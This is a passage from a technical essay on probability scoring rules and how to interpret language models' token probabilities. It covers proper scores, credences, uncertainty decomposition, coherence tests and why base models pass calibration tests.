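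Don Fallis and Peter Lewis have argued against the Brier score because it depends on how probability is divided among the wrong answers. Suppose a scientist gives three hypotheses probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and the first is true. An experiment rules out the third, so she rescales the others to 1/3 and 2/3. She has learned something true and become more confident in the right hypothesis, yet her Brier score worsens from −0.875 to −0.889.

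Dunn (2018) replies in *Accuracy, Verisimilitude, and Scoring Rules* that true evidence can mislead. In Dunn's example, three statements are all true, but someone gives a probability of 0.8 to the first being false and the other two true, 0.19 to the first being true and the other two false, and only 0.003 to all three being true. This person then learns that the first statement is true and rescales the remaining probabilities. Confidence in each of the other two statements falls from about 0.81 to 0.03. The log score improves because the probability that all three are true rises from 0.003 to 0.016. Dunn thinks the person is now worse off, and the Brier score does worsen, from −1.67 to −1.87.

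Dunn then shows that the Brier score does not track closeness to the truth either. Suppose instead that the second statement is true and the third false. This possibility has the same probabilities as the earlier one, 0.003 and then 0.016. The Brier scores don't change, but this time the person goes from being right about one statement to being right about two.

### Credit for near misses

Two models predict the last word of a review that reads "The film was good". One gives "good" a probability of 0.4 and "great" 0.6, while the other gives "good" 0.4 and "terrible" 0.6. Both get a log score of −0.916 and a Brier score of −0.72. The Brier score depends on how evenly a forecast spreads probability across the wrong words, but not on what those words mean.

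Giving credit for near misses can undermine honesty. In *Accuracy and Verisimilitude*, Schoenfield (2022) describes someone whose evidence supports a 90% chance that the solar system has eight planets and a 10% chance that it has one. If the score simply rewarded closeness, this person might report the 10% on seven instead of one, even though the evidence rules out seven, because the answer is probably eight and seven is closer to eight than one is.

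Oddie (2016), in *What Accuracy Could Not Be*, argues that credit for closeness is incompatible with propriety. Schoenfield replies that Oddie's condition is too strong. Suppose there are three planets. The condition requires a person who is certain of four to score at least as well as one who is split evenly between two and four. Both are off by one planet, but the second is less sure of something false, and a score could reasonably take that into account, as the Brier score does by giving the first person −2 and the second −1.5.

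Schoenfield's solution is to score a person's confidence in many overlapping claims and give natural ones, such as "there are at least six planets", more weight than contrived ones, such as "there are two or seven". A positively weighted sum of proper scores is also proper, so reporting one's actual confidence still gives the best expected score.

Weather forecasters use the ranked probability score for ordered outcomes. For every number n, it takes the squared error of the forecast's probability that the outcome is at most n, and the score is minus the sum of these errors. Suppose the true number of planets is eight. A forecast split evenly between seven and eight is wrong only about "at most seven" and scores −0.25. A forecast split evenly between one and eight makes the same error for every n from one to seven and scores −1.75.

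Log scores can also take the distance between outcomes into account. In *A Note on Verisimilitude and Accuracy*, McCutcheon merges two outcomes into one and takes the log score of the simplified forecast. He does this for every pair and adds up the scores, giving more weight to pairs that are close together. The first forecaster's mistake disappears when seven is merged with eight, and the second's when one is merged with eight. With weights of 1/(1 + distance), the first forecast scores −0.186 and the second −0.446. The rule is strictly proper but has no lower bound, and McCutcheon leaves open whether a bounded rule could do the same for any set of distances.

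When outcomes have no natural order, the energy score can use the distances between them. The score is minus the average distance from a random draw from the forecast to the actual outcome, plus half the average distance between two such draws. The second term keeps the score proper by offsetting the first term's penalty for spread that reflects a forecaster's real uncertainty. Waghmare and Ziegel note that anyone who can sample from a forecast can estimate this score without knowing its probabilities. To give "great" more credit than "terrible", a developer would need a numerical measure of distance in meaning, and any fault in that measure would carry over into the score.

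Distance-aware scores can also give surprising results. Waghmare and Ziegel say that the continuous ranked probability score, the version for quantities such as temperature, favours forecasts that put more probability close to the outcome. Du disputes this with an example that also works in whole degrees. One forecaster gives equal chances to 7, 8, 9, 15, 16 and 17 degrees, and another to 11, 12, 13, 19, 20 and 21. The temperature turns out to be 12. The first forecaster scores better, −1.78 against −2.11, because 12 lies in the middle of that forecast, even though the second put half the probability within one degree of 12 and the first put none within two degrees.

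### Scoring a whole text

For language models, the log score's most useful property is that a text's score is the sum of its token scores. A developer needs only one number per token to score a text, just as McCutcheon's tournament forecaster needs only 63 match probabilities to get the log score of the whole tournament.

A Brier score for the whole text would also need the squared probability of every text that didn't occur. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁵⁰ possible texts of 100 tokens. Even if someone could compute the score, it would barely distinguish a good model from a much worse one, because when every possible text has a tiny probability, the score is very close to −1 whichever text occurs.

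Shao and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring each token separately and adding the scores. Token-by-token Brier training is still strictly proper, since a model that assigns the right probabilities to every next token also assigns the right probabilities to whole texts. It also takes little extra compute, because the softmax has already computed the probability of every token in the vocabulary. Experiments are needed to tell whether it produces better models.

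However, the sum of the token scores can rank forecasts differently from the Brier score of the whole text. McCutcheon shows this with the weather in two cities. One forecaster gives rain a probability of 1/2 in both New York and Tokyo, and another gives it 1/3 in New York and 4/5 in Tokyo. Both treat the cities as independent, and it rains in both cities.

| Forecast of rain (New York, Tokyo) | Brier, cities scored separately | Brier, four joint outcomes | Log, either way |
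|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2, 1/2 | −1.000 | −0.750 | −1.386 |
| 1/3, 4/5 | −0.969 | −0.844 | −1.322 |

The second forecaster has the better Brier score when the cities are scored separately and the worse one when they are scored together. The log score is the same either way. A token-level Brier score for text therefore depends on how the software splits words into tokens. If a model gives "rainfall" a probability of 0.25, its log score is ln 0.25 whether the word is a single token or two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 each, but its Brier score will generally differ.

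The same property is relevant to another of Selten's objections. He wanted the expected loss from believing p when q is true to equal the expected loss from believing q when p is true. The Brier score satisfies this condition, but the log score doesn't. In McCutcheon's example, one forecaster gives 1/2 to an event with a true probability of 1/4, and another gives 1/4 to an independent event with a true probability of 1/2. Their expected Brier losses from these errors are equal. If each also gives the other's event its true probability, and both are scored on the four joint outcomes, the losses become 0.0625 and 0.078. They are no longer equal, even though neither forecaster has made a new mistake. Under the log score, the losses are 0.131 and 0.144 both before and after the second event is added.

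### What forecasting research recommends

All strictly proper scores rank a perfect forecast first, but real forecasts are imperfect. In one of Du's comparisons, the outcomes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Two forecasters get the mean right, but one gives a standard deviation of 2 and the other gives 0.5. Their expected scores are as follows.

| Score (higher is better) | Too wide (2) | Too narrow (0.5) | Preferred forecast |
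|---|---|---|---|
| Log | −1.737 | −2.226 | Too wide |
| Quadratic | 0.216 | 0.149 | Too wide |
| Spherical | 0.475 | 0.475 | Tie |
| Continuous ranked probability | −0.656 | −0.610 | Too narrow |

More data would not settle the disagreement, because these are already long-run averages. Waghmare and Ziegel conclude that users must choose a score to suit the application. In meteorology, the continuous ranked probability score is the most popular choice for numerical quantities. Among public forecasting sites, Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the log score.

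Du recommends always reporting the log score, alongside any other scores a researcher uses. First, differences in log score have a direct meaning. If a gambler spreads a fortune over the outcomes in proportion to one forecast, at fair odds set by another, the fortune grows at a rate equal to the difference between the forecasts' average log scores. Second, log score comparisons do not depend on the scale of measurement. In Du's example, one of two wind forecasts has the better continuous ranked probability score for wind speed. When both are converted to forecasts of wind power, which depends on the cube of speed, the other scores better for some outcomes, even though the conversion does not change the information in either forecast.

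*Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules* also favours the log score. It finds that the quadratic and spherical scores do poorly at ranking forecasters once the outcome is known. Forecasters who don't value each extra point equally, for instance because they dislike risk, may have a reason to report probabilities that differ from their beliefs, even under a proper rule. The paper finds that in many situations this affects the log score least.

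The log score is well suited to next-token training because token scores add up exactly to the score of the whole text, and because it is sensitive to unlikely tokens. It is less suited to a small number of high-stakes forecasts, where one surprise can dominate the average, and to numerical estimates where a close answer is almost as good as an exact one.

| Score | Bounded? | Sensitivity to unlikely outcomes | Adding up over a text | Information required |
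|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | No, minus infinity at zero probability | High | Token scores sum exactly to the score of the text | Probability of the actual outcome |
| Brier | Yes, from −2 to 0 | Low | Token scores can be summed, but the sum is not the score of the text | Probability of every outcome |
| Spherical | Yes, from 0 to 1 | Very low | As for Brier | Probability of every outcome |
| Ranked probability and energy | Only if distances between outcomes are | Depends on distance | As for Brier | An order or distances, plus the forecast's probabilities or samples from it |

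## What a pretrained model's probabilities are beliefs about

Next-token training with the log score rewards accurate probabilities for text. Someone who reads a model's 0.8 as an 80% chance that a statement is true assumes that the model's probabilities match its training text, that the text matches the world, and that the model holds beliefs. The log score directly supports only the first of these assumptions.

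### What the log score selects

Under the log score, the best possible model gives each token x after a context c the probability p(x | c), the share of c's occurrences in the training text that continue with x. This optimum does not depend on whether the writers were right. If 900 of every 1,000 passages containing "Seen from the Moon, the Great Wall of China is" continue with "visible", the best probability for "visible" is 0.9, even though nobody could see the wall from the Moon.

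Taken literally, the training objective also favours memorisation. Most long contexts occur only once, so p(x | c) is 1 for whatever came next, and a model that had memorised every document would get a perfect score. But developers want good predictions on new text from the same sources. The best prediction for new text is the conditional distribution in the wider body of writing that the training text samples. A network can approach that distribution only by generalising from similar contexts.

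Locality makes this generalisation more important. Suppose a context occurs once, the next token is "Canberra", and the model gave it 0.6. The score is ln 0.6 whether the other 0.4 was on "Sydney" or on "banana". The training step raises the network's number for "Canberra" and lowers the number for every other token in proportion to its current probability, so it adds no information about which of the other tokens was more plausible. If the context recurred thousands of times, the frequencies of the tokens that followed would show how to divide the 0.4. With one occurrence, normalisation fixes the total, but the split between "Sydney" and "banana" has to come from what the network learned elsewhere.

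### Eliciting a belief and selecting a model

The weather forecaster already had beliefs and had to decide what to report. A proper score gave the forecaster a reason to report them honestly. Pretraining involves no such decision. The training program adjusts the network's weights to raise the score, and the probabilities p are frequencies in text outside the network. The inequality that makes honest reporting the forecaster's best strategy also implies that the network's expected score is highest when its probabilities equal p.

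A table of word counts can reach the same optimum. For each context, dividing the count of each next word by the total gives the probabilities with the highest average log score on that text. Few people would say that the table believes anything. Propriety determines which probabilities are optimal, but it doesn't settle whether a model fitted to them has beliefs.

A pretrained model's probabilities don't depend on a continuing incentive. A forecaster who wants only a high score has no reason to be honest once the scoring stops, but a network keeps computing the same probabilities it did at the end of training. Those probabilities change when developers resume training with a different objective.

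### From text to events

*Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2026) distinguishes three tasks that people often confuse: estimating how text continues, predicting a response, and estimating the probability of an event. Its example is a biased coin. Suppose the coin lands heads 70% of the time. The probability a model should give the word "heads" to optimize its log score depends on the kind of text it learned from.

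| Text about the coin | Best probability for "heads" |
|---|---|
| Writers report every flip | 0.70 |
| Writers report every head but only half the tails | 0.82 |
| Writers guess unseen flips and want to be right | 1.00 |

Only the faithful reports give the probability of the event. The guesses don't, even though every writer knows the coin's bias. Wagner and Abend point out that guesses would reveal the bias only if the writers had correct beliefs and guessed at random in proportion to them, which is a poor way to be accurate. Someone who always guesses heads is right 70% of the time, while someone who guesses heads on a random 70% of flips is right only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²).

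Reporting biases are common. Wagner and Abend cite a finding that language models lean towards describing bananas as green, presumably because writers rarely mention that a banana is yellow.

In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) gave open models 50 prompt variants such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on" and compared the probabilities of "heads" and "tails". Every model favoured heads. When the prompt stated the coin's bias, base models still gave heads a probability of roughly 60% to 80%, whatever the stated figure. Listing actual flips in the prompt worked much better. Three flips brought the probabilities noticeably closer to the coin's bias, though even 100 left a gap.

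Wagner and Abend's distinction may explain this. A run of reported flips is evidence that the writer reports both outcomes, so the best prediction of the text comes closer to the best prediction of the coin. A sentence about the coin's bias doesn't rule out that the writer is about to mention heads for some reason other than the coin landing heads.

The wording of a request can also change the task. Suppose "are" follows "The keys to the cabinet" 60% of the time. A model that continues the phrase should give "are" a probability of 0.6, but a model asked which word is most likely to follow should answer "are" almost every time. Wagner and Abend argue that these two distributions ought to differ, and that researchers who treat the difference as a flaw are mistaken.

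The same issue affects how to interpret *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026). It showed coin flips to seven instruction-tuned models, asked them to predict the next flip, and used each model's probability of heads as its estimate of the coin's bias. Smaller models' estimates often stayed too close to 50%, while larger models' estimates often went too far towards 0% or 100%. *BayesBench* treats the extreme estimates as excessive updating. But if a coin seems to favour heads, always predicting heads gives the best chance of being right, so some of the apparent overconfidence may come from asking for a prediction.

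Wagner and Abend's remedy is to ask the model to write out a probability. Even someone who cares only about accuracy should then give the probability they believe, because it is now the correct answer. But for a pretrained model, a written "70%" is also text, and the probability the model assigns to it depends on which numbers writers tend to use. Wagner and Abend accept that stated probabilities need further training and are often poorly calibrated. The best argument that token probabilities are already good enough is that base models often pass calibration tests on exam questions.

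### Whether a pretrained model has beliefs

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, argue that a model that has only been pretrained has no beliefs, even if its internal states represent the world accurately. A false belief is defective because it is false, but someone who falsely imagines being the head chef of a French restaurant has made no mistake. In a pretrained network, they say, an internal state is defective only if it makes the text predictions worse. A simplified, false picture of the world that improved the predictions would therefore be serving its purpose.

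One objection is that these models know the capital of France, and knowing something requires believing it. Hofweber and colleagues reply that people can learn from things that know nothing, as when they look up facts in a dictionary or learn about wildlife from tracks in the snow.

Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021), in *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that we predict a raccoon's behaviour by reasoning as if it had beliefs, whatever technical name we give to the state of its brain. On this view, whether a state counts as a belief depends less on what it is for than on whether it behaves like one. For example, a model that treats "a viper is a vertebrate" as true should also treat "a viper has a brain" as true, and its answers should stay the same when the statements are reworded. Hase and colleagues tested models with about 100 million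 parameters, tuned to check facts or answer questions. Consistency under rewording was below 70%, and consistency with implied facts was mixed. These models were tiny by current standards, so the results are weak evidence about what larger ones can do.

Hofweber and colleagues allow that later training for truthfulness could turn a model's states into beliefs, but they acknowledge that human raters reward what they think is true. Training could then replace the gap between text and world with a gap between the raters' opinions and the world. For someone deciding whether to rely on a model's probabilities, Dennett's approach is more useful because it leads to tests. Passing them would still not satisfy someone who thinks a belief must have truth as its purpose.

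In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) consider it plausible but unproven that language models have credences, or degrees of belief. Researchers can train a probe, a small separate network, to predict from a model's internal activity whether a statement is true. Such probes do better than chance, so the model must carry some information about truth. Keeling and Street point out that this information might not play the role of a belief and might not come in degrees.

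### From tokens to statements

A language model assigns probabilities to tokens, but its credences, if it has any, are in statements. Keeling and Street call a rule for deriving credences from token probabilities a bridge principle. Suppose that after "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" a model assigns a probability of 0.50 to "Yes", 0.10 to other affirmations such as "Absolutely", 0.15 to "No" and its equivalents, 0.15 to "Probably", and 0.10 to irrelevant replies.

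| Bridge principle | Calculation | Credence |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Yes" | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Sum of all affirmations | 0.50 + 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Affirmations as a share of affirmations and denials | 0.60 ÷ 0.75 | 0.80 |

Hofweber and colleagues start with the probability of "yes" and settle on the share in the last row. The strength of this share is that it gives a number for any statement. It uses only the model's own probabilities and leaves out evasive replies that reveal nothing about the statement.

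Keeling and Street reject all three principles. Counting only "Yes" arbitrarily leaves out "Absolutely". Adding up the affirmations gives too low a number, because some probability always goes to irrelevant tokens such as "triangle" or "Basingstoke". Taking the share solves that problem but discards "Probably" along with "triangle", even though "Probably" expresses a real attitude to the statement. The credence becomes 0.83 if "Probably" counts as a full affirmation, and 0.78 if it counts as 70% yes and 30% no. Keeling and Street see no obvious way to combine the probability of a word with the degree of confidence it expresses.

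Hofweber and colleagues deliberately leave such hedges out of their definition of credence. They regard "I am quite sure" as a comment on the speaker's confidence, which ought to match the credence, and including it in the definition would make that match harder to test. This is a good reason to exclude hedges, but excluding them makes the measure fragile. If a model puts 95% of its probability on "Probably", the credence depends on how the remaining 5% is divided.

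Keeling and Street's other objection is harder to answer. "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?" means the same as the original question but can produce different probabilities. Hofweber and colleagues use one standard wording, "Is it the case that...?", which gives a definite number but no reason to prefer that wording. Averaging over many wordings would make the result less arbitrary, but Keeling and Street would still want a reason to think the average tracks a credence.

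For open questions, researchers find the model's answer distribution by adding up the probabilities of all the wordings of each answer, such as "Fincher", "David Fincher" and "It was David Fincher". They can also estimate it by sampling many replies and counting. Keeling and Street warn that the sampling settings affect the counts, and they suggest sampling at temperature 1 from the whole vocabulary. For example, if two answers have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, each written as one token, sampling at temperature 0.5 changes the shares to 0.84 and 0.16. Grouping the replies also takes judgement, and Wagner and Abend ask which group "probably heads" belongs in.

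### Uncertainty about the writer

A pretrained model's answer distribution also depends on who seems to be answering. Wagner and Abend use the shape of the Earth as an example. In a 2022 survey of American adults, about 80% said it was round, 10% said it was flat and 10% were unsure. A model that perfectly predicted these respondents would give "flat" a probability of 10%, however much astronomy it had learned.

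Now suppose the text before the answer contains a phrase that people who think the Earth is flat use 20 times as often as everyone else. By Bayes' rule, the probability of "flat" rises to (0.1 × 20) ÷ (0.1 × 20 + 0.9) = 69%, because the phrase is evidence about what the writer believes, though not about the Earth's shape.

This kind of uncertainty can look exactly like ignorance of the fact. Suppose a bridge opened in 1931. If 70% of writers have checked the records and write 1931, while the other 30% copy a guidebook's misprint and write 1932, a model that has learned these frequencies assigns 70% to 1931. A model could also assign 70% to 1931 if all writers gave the same year but it hadn't learned which one.

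| Model's probability | Writers disagree | Model doesn't know the year |
|---|---|---|
| This writer puts 1931 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| The same, after learning that the writer checked the records | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Two independent writers both put 1931 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| A second writer puts 1931, given that the first did | 0.70 | 1.00 |

The first row, which is what a user would see, doesn't distinguish the cases. A prompt that identifies a reliable writer can recover the right answer with full confidence if writers disagree, but it changes nothing if the model doesn't know the year. A real model may have some of each problem, or may fail to recognise which writers are reliable.

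Uncertainty about the speaker can also matter in ordinary use. Samanta and colleagues tested how well models judge the urgency of patients' complaints, where "worst pain ever" might come from a hypochondriac with a minor ailment or from a critically ill patient who describes symptoms accurately. Larger models were better at working out how a patient tended to talk, but this did not reliably improve their judgements of urgency.

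### Chance and ignorance

The bottom half of the table points to a general limit on what a single probability can express. Suppose one coin is known to be fair, while another has either two heads or two tails, with equal probability. The probability of heads on one toss is 0.5 for both coins. The probability of two heads in a row is 0.25 for the fair coin and 0.5 for the other, because a first toss of heads shows that both sides are heads.

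Statisticians call the fair coin's uncertainty aleatoric, meaning it comes from chance, and the other coin's epistemic, meaning it comes from ignorance. Most real cases lie between these extremes. The last column of the following table is the chance of two heads in two flips minus the square of the chance of heads on a single flip, which equals the variance of the coin's unknown bias.

| What the forecaster knows about the coin | One head | Two heads | Variance |
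|---|---|---|---|
| It is fair | 0.5 | 0.250 | 0 |
| Every bias was equally likely, and 50 of 100 flips were heads | 0.5 | 0.252 | 0.002 |
| Every bias is equally likely, and there have been no flips | 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.083 |
| It has two heads or two tails | 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.250 |

These forecasters all give the same forecast for a single flip, so any scoring rule for that flip gives them the same score. For the same reason, Samanta and colleagues note that a model's probability for the next flip does not reveal its full range of beliefs about the coin's bias.

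Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, solve the problem by changing the data. They collect two independent answers to each question and train a model to predict both, still using the log score. The model predicts the second answer with the first as input. If its probabilities already match how people answer the question, the first answer shouldn't change its prediction of the second. The more the prediction changes, the more the model had left to learn.

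For an answer y, their variance estimate is q(y)[q(y | y) − q(y)], where q(y | y) is the probability that the second person gives y after the first person did. The coin with identical sides gives 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25, as in the table. They prove that a model calibrated on pairs gives the right average variance across the questions it can't tell apart, and that the reverse holds. The proof makes no assumptions about how people's answers arise.

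Johnson and colleagues tested the method on small, ambiguous photographs that more than 50 people had labelled. Each method predicted what share of people would choose each label and estimated its own squared error.

| Method | Estimated error, standard task | Actual error | Estimated error, harder task | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best model trained on pairs | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |
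| Eight separately trained networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |

Developers often train several networks and treat disagreement between them as a measure of ignorance. Here the eight networks disagreed equally on both tasks, even though their errors nearly tripled on the harder one.

In another experiment, a small language model learned to respond to requests such as "Tell me about digit 24 of π" with any of several true statements, such as one saying that the digit is even or one giving its spelling. Each correct statement can have a low probability because there are many others, so the useful quantity is the ratio q(y) ÷ q(y | y), which should be 1 when the model already knows how people respond. In theory, the share of false statements should be no more than 1 minus the average ratio, and the results usually stayed within that limit. Rejecting statements with ratios far from 1 filtered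 out falsehoods at least as well as the usual methods. In rare cases, though, the ratio was about 10,000 or more, typically after the model had generated a garbled first answer.

*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to any number of answers. In their example, a model gives a 50% chance that a patient's X-ray shows they need a cast. If every such scan is ambiguous, two doctors' independent opinions will be yes-yes, yes-no, no-yes and no-no equally often. If half the scans clearly need a cast and half clearly don't, the doctors will always agree. Ahdritz and colleagues call a model higher-order calibrated if it predicts the correct mixture of probabilities for each group of cases that it can't tell apart. More labels per case allow a closer approximation to higher-order calibration, but two are enough to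 separate chance from ignorance if the measure of uncertainty is based on the Brier score.

Predicting a range of probabilities doesn't guarantee that the range is meaningful. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) points out that errors can cancel out when forecasts with the same average but different spreads are pooled. Suppose events given a narrow range around 50% happen 40% of the time, and an equal number given a wide range around 50% happen 60% of the time. The pooled forecasts look calibrated, even though neither group is calibrated separately.

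The need for repeated answers is a serious limitation. Ahdritz and colleagues note that a patient's health outcome happens only once. *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025), which extends pair prediction to numerical quantities, confirms that training on single outcomes gives only the total uncertainty unless developers make assumptions about how the data arose. Ordinary web text contains some repeated outcomes, such as series of coin flips. Independent answers to the same factual question are probably much rarer within one document, since people who reply have usually read the earlier replies.

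Pair prediction also measures ignorance of how people answer, which is different from ignorance of the world. If every writer repeats the guidebook's misprint of 1932, a model trained on pairs will assign that answer a high probability.

### Whether the probabilities fit together

Probabilities that represent beliefs about the world should also be consistent with one another. Suppose a model gives a claim 0.7 and its negation 0.6. Lowering both by 0.15, to 0.55 and 0.45, makes them add up to 1. It also reduces the total squared error from 0.45 to 0.405 if the claim is true, and from 0.65 to 0.605 if it is false. James Joyce proved that any set of credences that breaks the rules of probability can be improved in this way, whatever the facts are. Hofweber and colleagues use this result to argue that a model trained for truthfulness ought to be coherent.

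They don't think the argument applies to a pretrained model, because the text it learns from is inconsistent. The model's probabilities for text are automatically coherent, since the chain rule combines them into a single distribution over all possible documents. But no law of probability connects its probability of "yes" after "Is this drug safe?" with its probability of "yes" after "Is this drug unsafe?", because the two answers follow different texts. If most answers to each question are "yes", a perfect model of the text will give "yes" a probability above 0.5 in both cases. Hofweber and colleagues describe related experiments with models pretrained on partly synthetic text, in which the models' probabilities appeared to reflect how inconsistent the text was.

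*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) takes a stricter view. Separate prompts about related facts give separate estimates, but the facts belong to one world. If no single probability distribution fits all the estimates, either the model's beliefs are incoherent or the method of reading them is faulty.

The method used to read a model's probabilities matters. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) asked models whether a label applied to a passage and, separately, whether it did not apply. The two probabilities of "yes" should add up to 1. They used 480 such pairs of questions to compare Jev, a commercial model trained to return probabilities, with the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B, whose probabilities they read in two ways.

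| Model and method | Average distance of the sum from 1 |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, probability of the first token | 0.293 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, stated probability | 0.122 |
| Jev, returned probability | 0.064 |

In 196 of the 480 pairs, Qwen's first-token probability was higher for "no" than for "yes" on both the statement and its negation. A program that acted on the more likely answer would have rejected both. This is evidence against treating the probability of "yes" as a credence without also asking about the negation.

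The strongest recent models can do much better when they state their probabilities. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested whether models' answers agree with their own intermediate judgements. Suppose a model assigns probability 0.6 to a news source being careful, and thinks a report has probability 0.9 of being true if the source is careful and 0.4 if it is careless. It should then give the report a probability of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.70. Potash asked for each number in a separate conversation. On average, the direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from the calculated ones by only 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points.

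Other models had larger gaps, for different reasons. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 had the same average gap, but GLM's mostly varied with the wording of the question, so averaging its answers to several wordings would reduce it, while much of Gemini's remained under every wording. In all seven models that Potash tested, larger gaps went with less accurate answers. This is partly inevitable, since two conflicting answers can't both be right, but it means a user can use the gap to spot unreliable probabilities without knowing the truth.

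Exact coherence is a much higher standard. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) checked whether models' probabilities for conditional statements satisfied four inequalities at once, to within one part in 100 million. At most 0.206% of cases passed for any combination of model and subject. The pass rate alone doesn't show whether the violations are large enough to matter.

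*Revealed Rationality* (2026) measures the violations by how much a gambler could be sure of winning by betting against the model's stated probabilities. It recommends giving the model one role, such as a weather forecaster, and testing coherence only within that role. This is sensible for a system that learned from many writers. If a model gives a treatment a 20% chance of working when it answers as an oncologist and 80% when it answers as a wellness blogger, it may have correctly predicted what each would say.

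## Testing a pretrained model for calibration, and why it often passes

Next-token training does not check whether an answer is true. Yet when researchers test a base model by comparing its probabilities with how often its answers are correct, the two often agree closely. This agreement is the best reason to read the probabilities as more than a description of text. How strong this evidence is depends on how the test works and on why a model trained only to predict text would pass it.

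### Reading off the options

The simplest test uses multiple-choice questions. The researcher gives the model a question with lettered options, ends the prompt with "Answer:", and reads the model's probabilities for the tokens A, B, C and D. Suppose these are 0.45, 0.18, 0.18 and 0.09. The remaining 0.10 is on tokens that aren't options, so the researcher divides by 0.90 and gets 0.50, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.10. The model's confidence in A is 50%, and a reliability diagram compares such confidences with accuracy over many questions. According to *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025), there is strong evidence that base models are usually calibrated in this sense.

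Without the rescaling, the model would look less confident than it is. If the model favours the letter A whatever it stands for, the numbers will reflect that too, and the researcher has to shuffle the options to detect this. The options also provide information, so a model that can't recall the year of a battle may still be able to rule out three of the four years listed. A good result is therefore weak evidence of how the model would do on the same question without options.

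### Sampling answers to open questions

For open questions, the usual test estimates the model's answer distribution by sampling. The researcher draws, say, 50 answers at temperature 1 and groups them by meaning. If 35 name Canberra, 12 name Sydney and 3 name Melbourne, the model's confidence in Canberra is 70%. The researcher then checks whether the top answer is correct and repeats the process for thousands of questions. The model passes if top answers with a share of about 70% are correct about 70% of the time, and likewise at other levels. Nakkiran and colleagues call this semantic calibration.

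Each step can spoil the result. The prompt matters because a base model predicts what some writer would say next, and careless examples would suggest a writer who makes mistakes. Nakkiran and colleagues begin every prompt with five solved examples, which set the format and suggest a writer who gets the answers right.

A temperature below 1 exaggerates the differences between a model's probabilities, which makes a calibrated model look overconfident. *Semantic-Level Confidence Calibration of Language Models via Temperature Scaling* (Lamb et al., 2025) found that adjusting the temperature effectively improves calibration over meanings. A test at any temperature other than 1 therefore measures the effect of the temperature as well as the model's calibration.

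If the software that groups answers treats "Seattle" and "Seattle, WA" as different, a share of 70% might split into 40% and 30%, making the model look underconfident. If it merges "1931" with "the early 1930s", the share is too high. For mathematics, Nakkiran and colleagues extract the final answer and compare the text. For other questions, they use a second language model to shorten each reply to its core and identify which replies agree, so the second model's mistakes also affect the result.

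Counting also has a less obvious bias, which is that it tends to overstate the probability of the leading answer. If a model is equally likely to give either of two answers, ten samples will often split unevenly, and the leading answer's share will average 62% instead of 50%. With 50 samples the average is still 56%. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) identify this as the winner's curse in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*. The term comes from auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the prize. To correct the bias, they pick the top answer from one half of the samples and measure its share in the other half. That share is right on average for the answer picked, although that answer will sometimes be the runner-up.

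Wang and colleagues tried both methods on five commercial models and three sets of questions, with 50 samples per question. Splitting the samples lowered the ECE in all 15 combinations, by 0.006 to 0.020. This correction is small for these tuned models, whose ECE ranged from 0.17 to 0.69, but it could matter for a base model with an error close to zero. Nakkiran and colleagues use the same 50 samples for both steps, so even a perfectly calibrated model would look slightly overconfident in their test.

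The share of samples that give an answer measures only how consistently a model gives it, and a model can give the same wrong answer every time. On one set of factual questions, Wang and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6, a tuned model, gave its most common answer in 83.5% of samples on average, but that answer was correct for only 48.2% of the questions. So we need to explain why consistency and accuracy should match in a base model.

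### A miscalibrated model has an easy way to improve

Nakkiran and colleagues start their explanation with a base model that fails the test. When its top answer has a probability of 70%, that answer is right only 60% of the time. Someone could lower this model's loss without teaching it any new facts. They could multiply the probability of each wording of the top answer by 0.643 on every question where the model's confidence is 70%, then rescale all the probabilities to sum to 1. The top answer's probability falls from 0.70 to 0.45, the other answers' total stays at 0.30, and rescaling brings the top answer to 0.60. Statisticians call this adjustment exponential tilting.

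The probability of every wording of the top answer changes by the same factor, so the effect on the log score depends only on whether the top answer is correct. When it is correct, in 60% of cases, the score falls by ln(0.7/0.6) = 0.154. In the other 40%, the correct text is among the remaining answers, and the score rises by ln(0.4/0.3) = 0.288. The average gain is 0.4 × 0.288 − 0.6 × 0.154, or about 0.023 nats per question (a nat is the unit of the log score when it uses natural logarithms), which is more than other factors give.

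| Factor applied to the top answer | New confidence | Average gain in log score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 0.700 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.651 | 0.017 |
| 0.643 | 0.600 | 0.023 |
| 0.5 | 0.538 | 0.015 |
| 0.4 | 0.483 | −0.005 |

The general result takes little more work. Take all the questions on which the model has confidence c, let a be the share it gets right, and write the factor as eᵗ, so that t = 0 means no change. Tilting changes the average loss by

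ln(1 − c + ceᵗ) − at

The slope of this expression at t = 0 is c − a. If confidence and accuracy differ, a small tilt in the right direction lowers the loss. If they are equal, the slope is zero, and because the expression is convex in t, no tilt lowers the loss. A model is therefore calibrated exactly when no tilt, chosen according to its confidence, would lower its loss. Nakkiran and colleagues call such a model locally loss-optimal. "Local" here refers to simple adjustments of an existing model, not to local scores.

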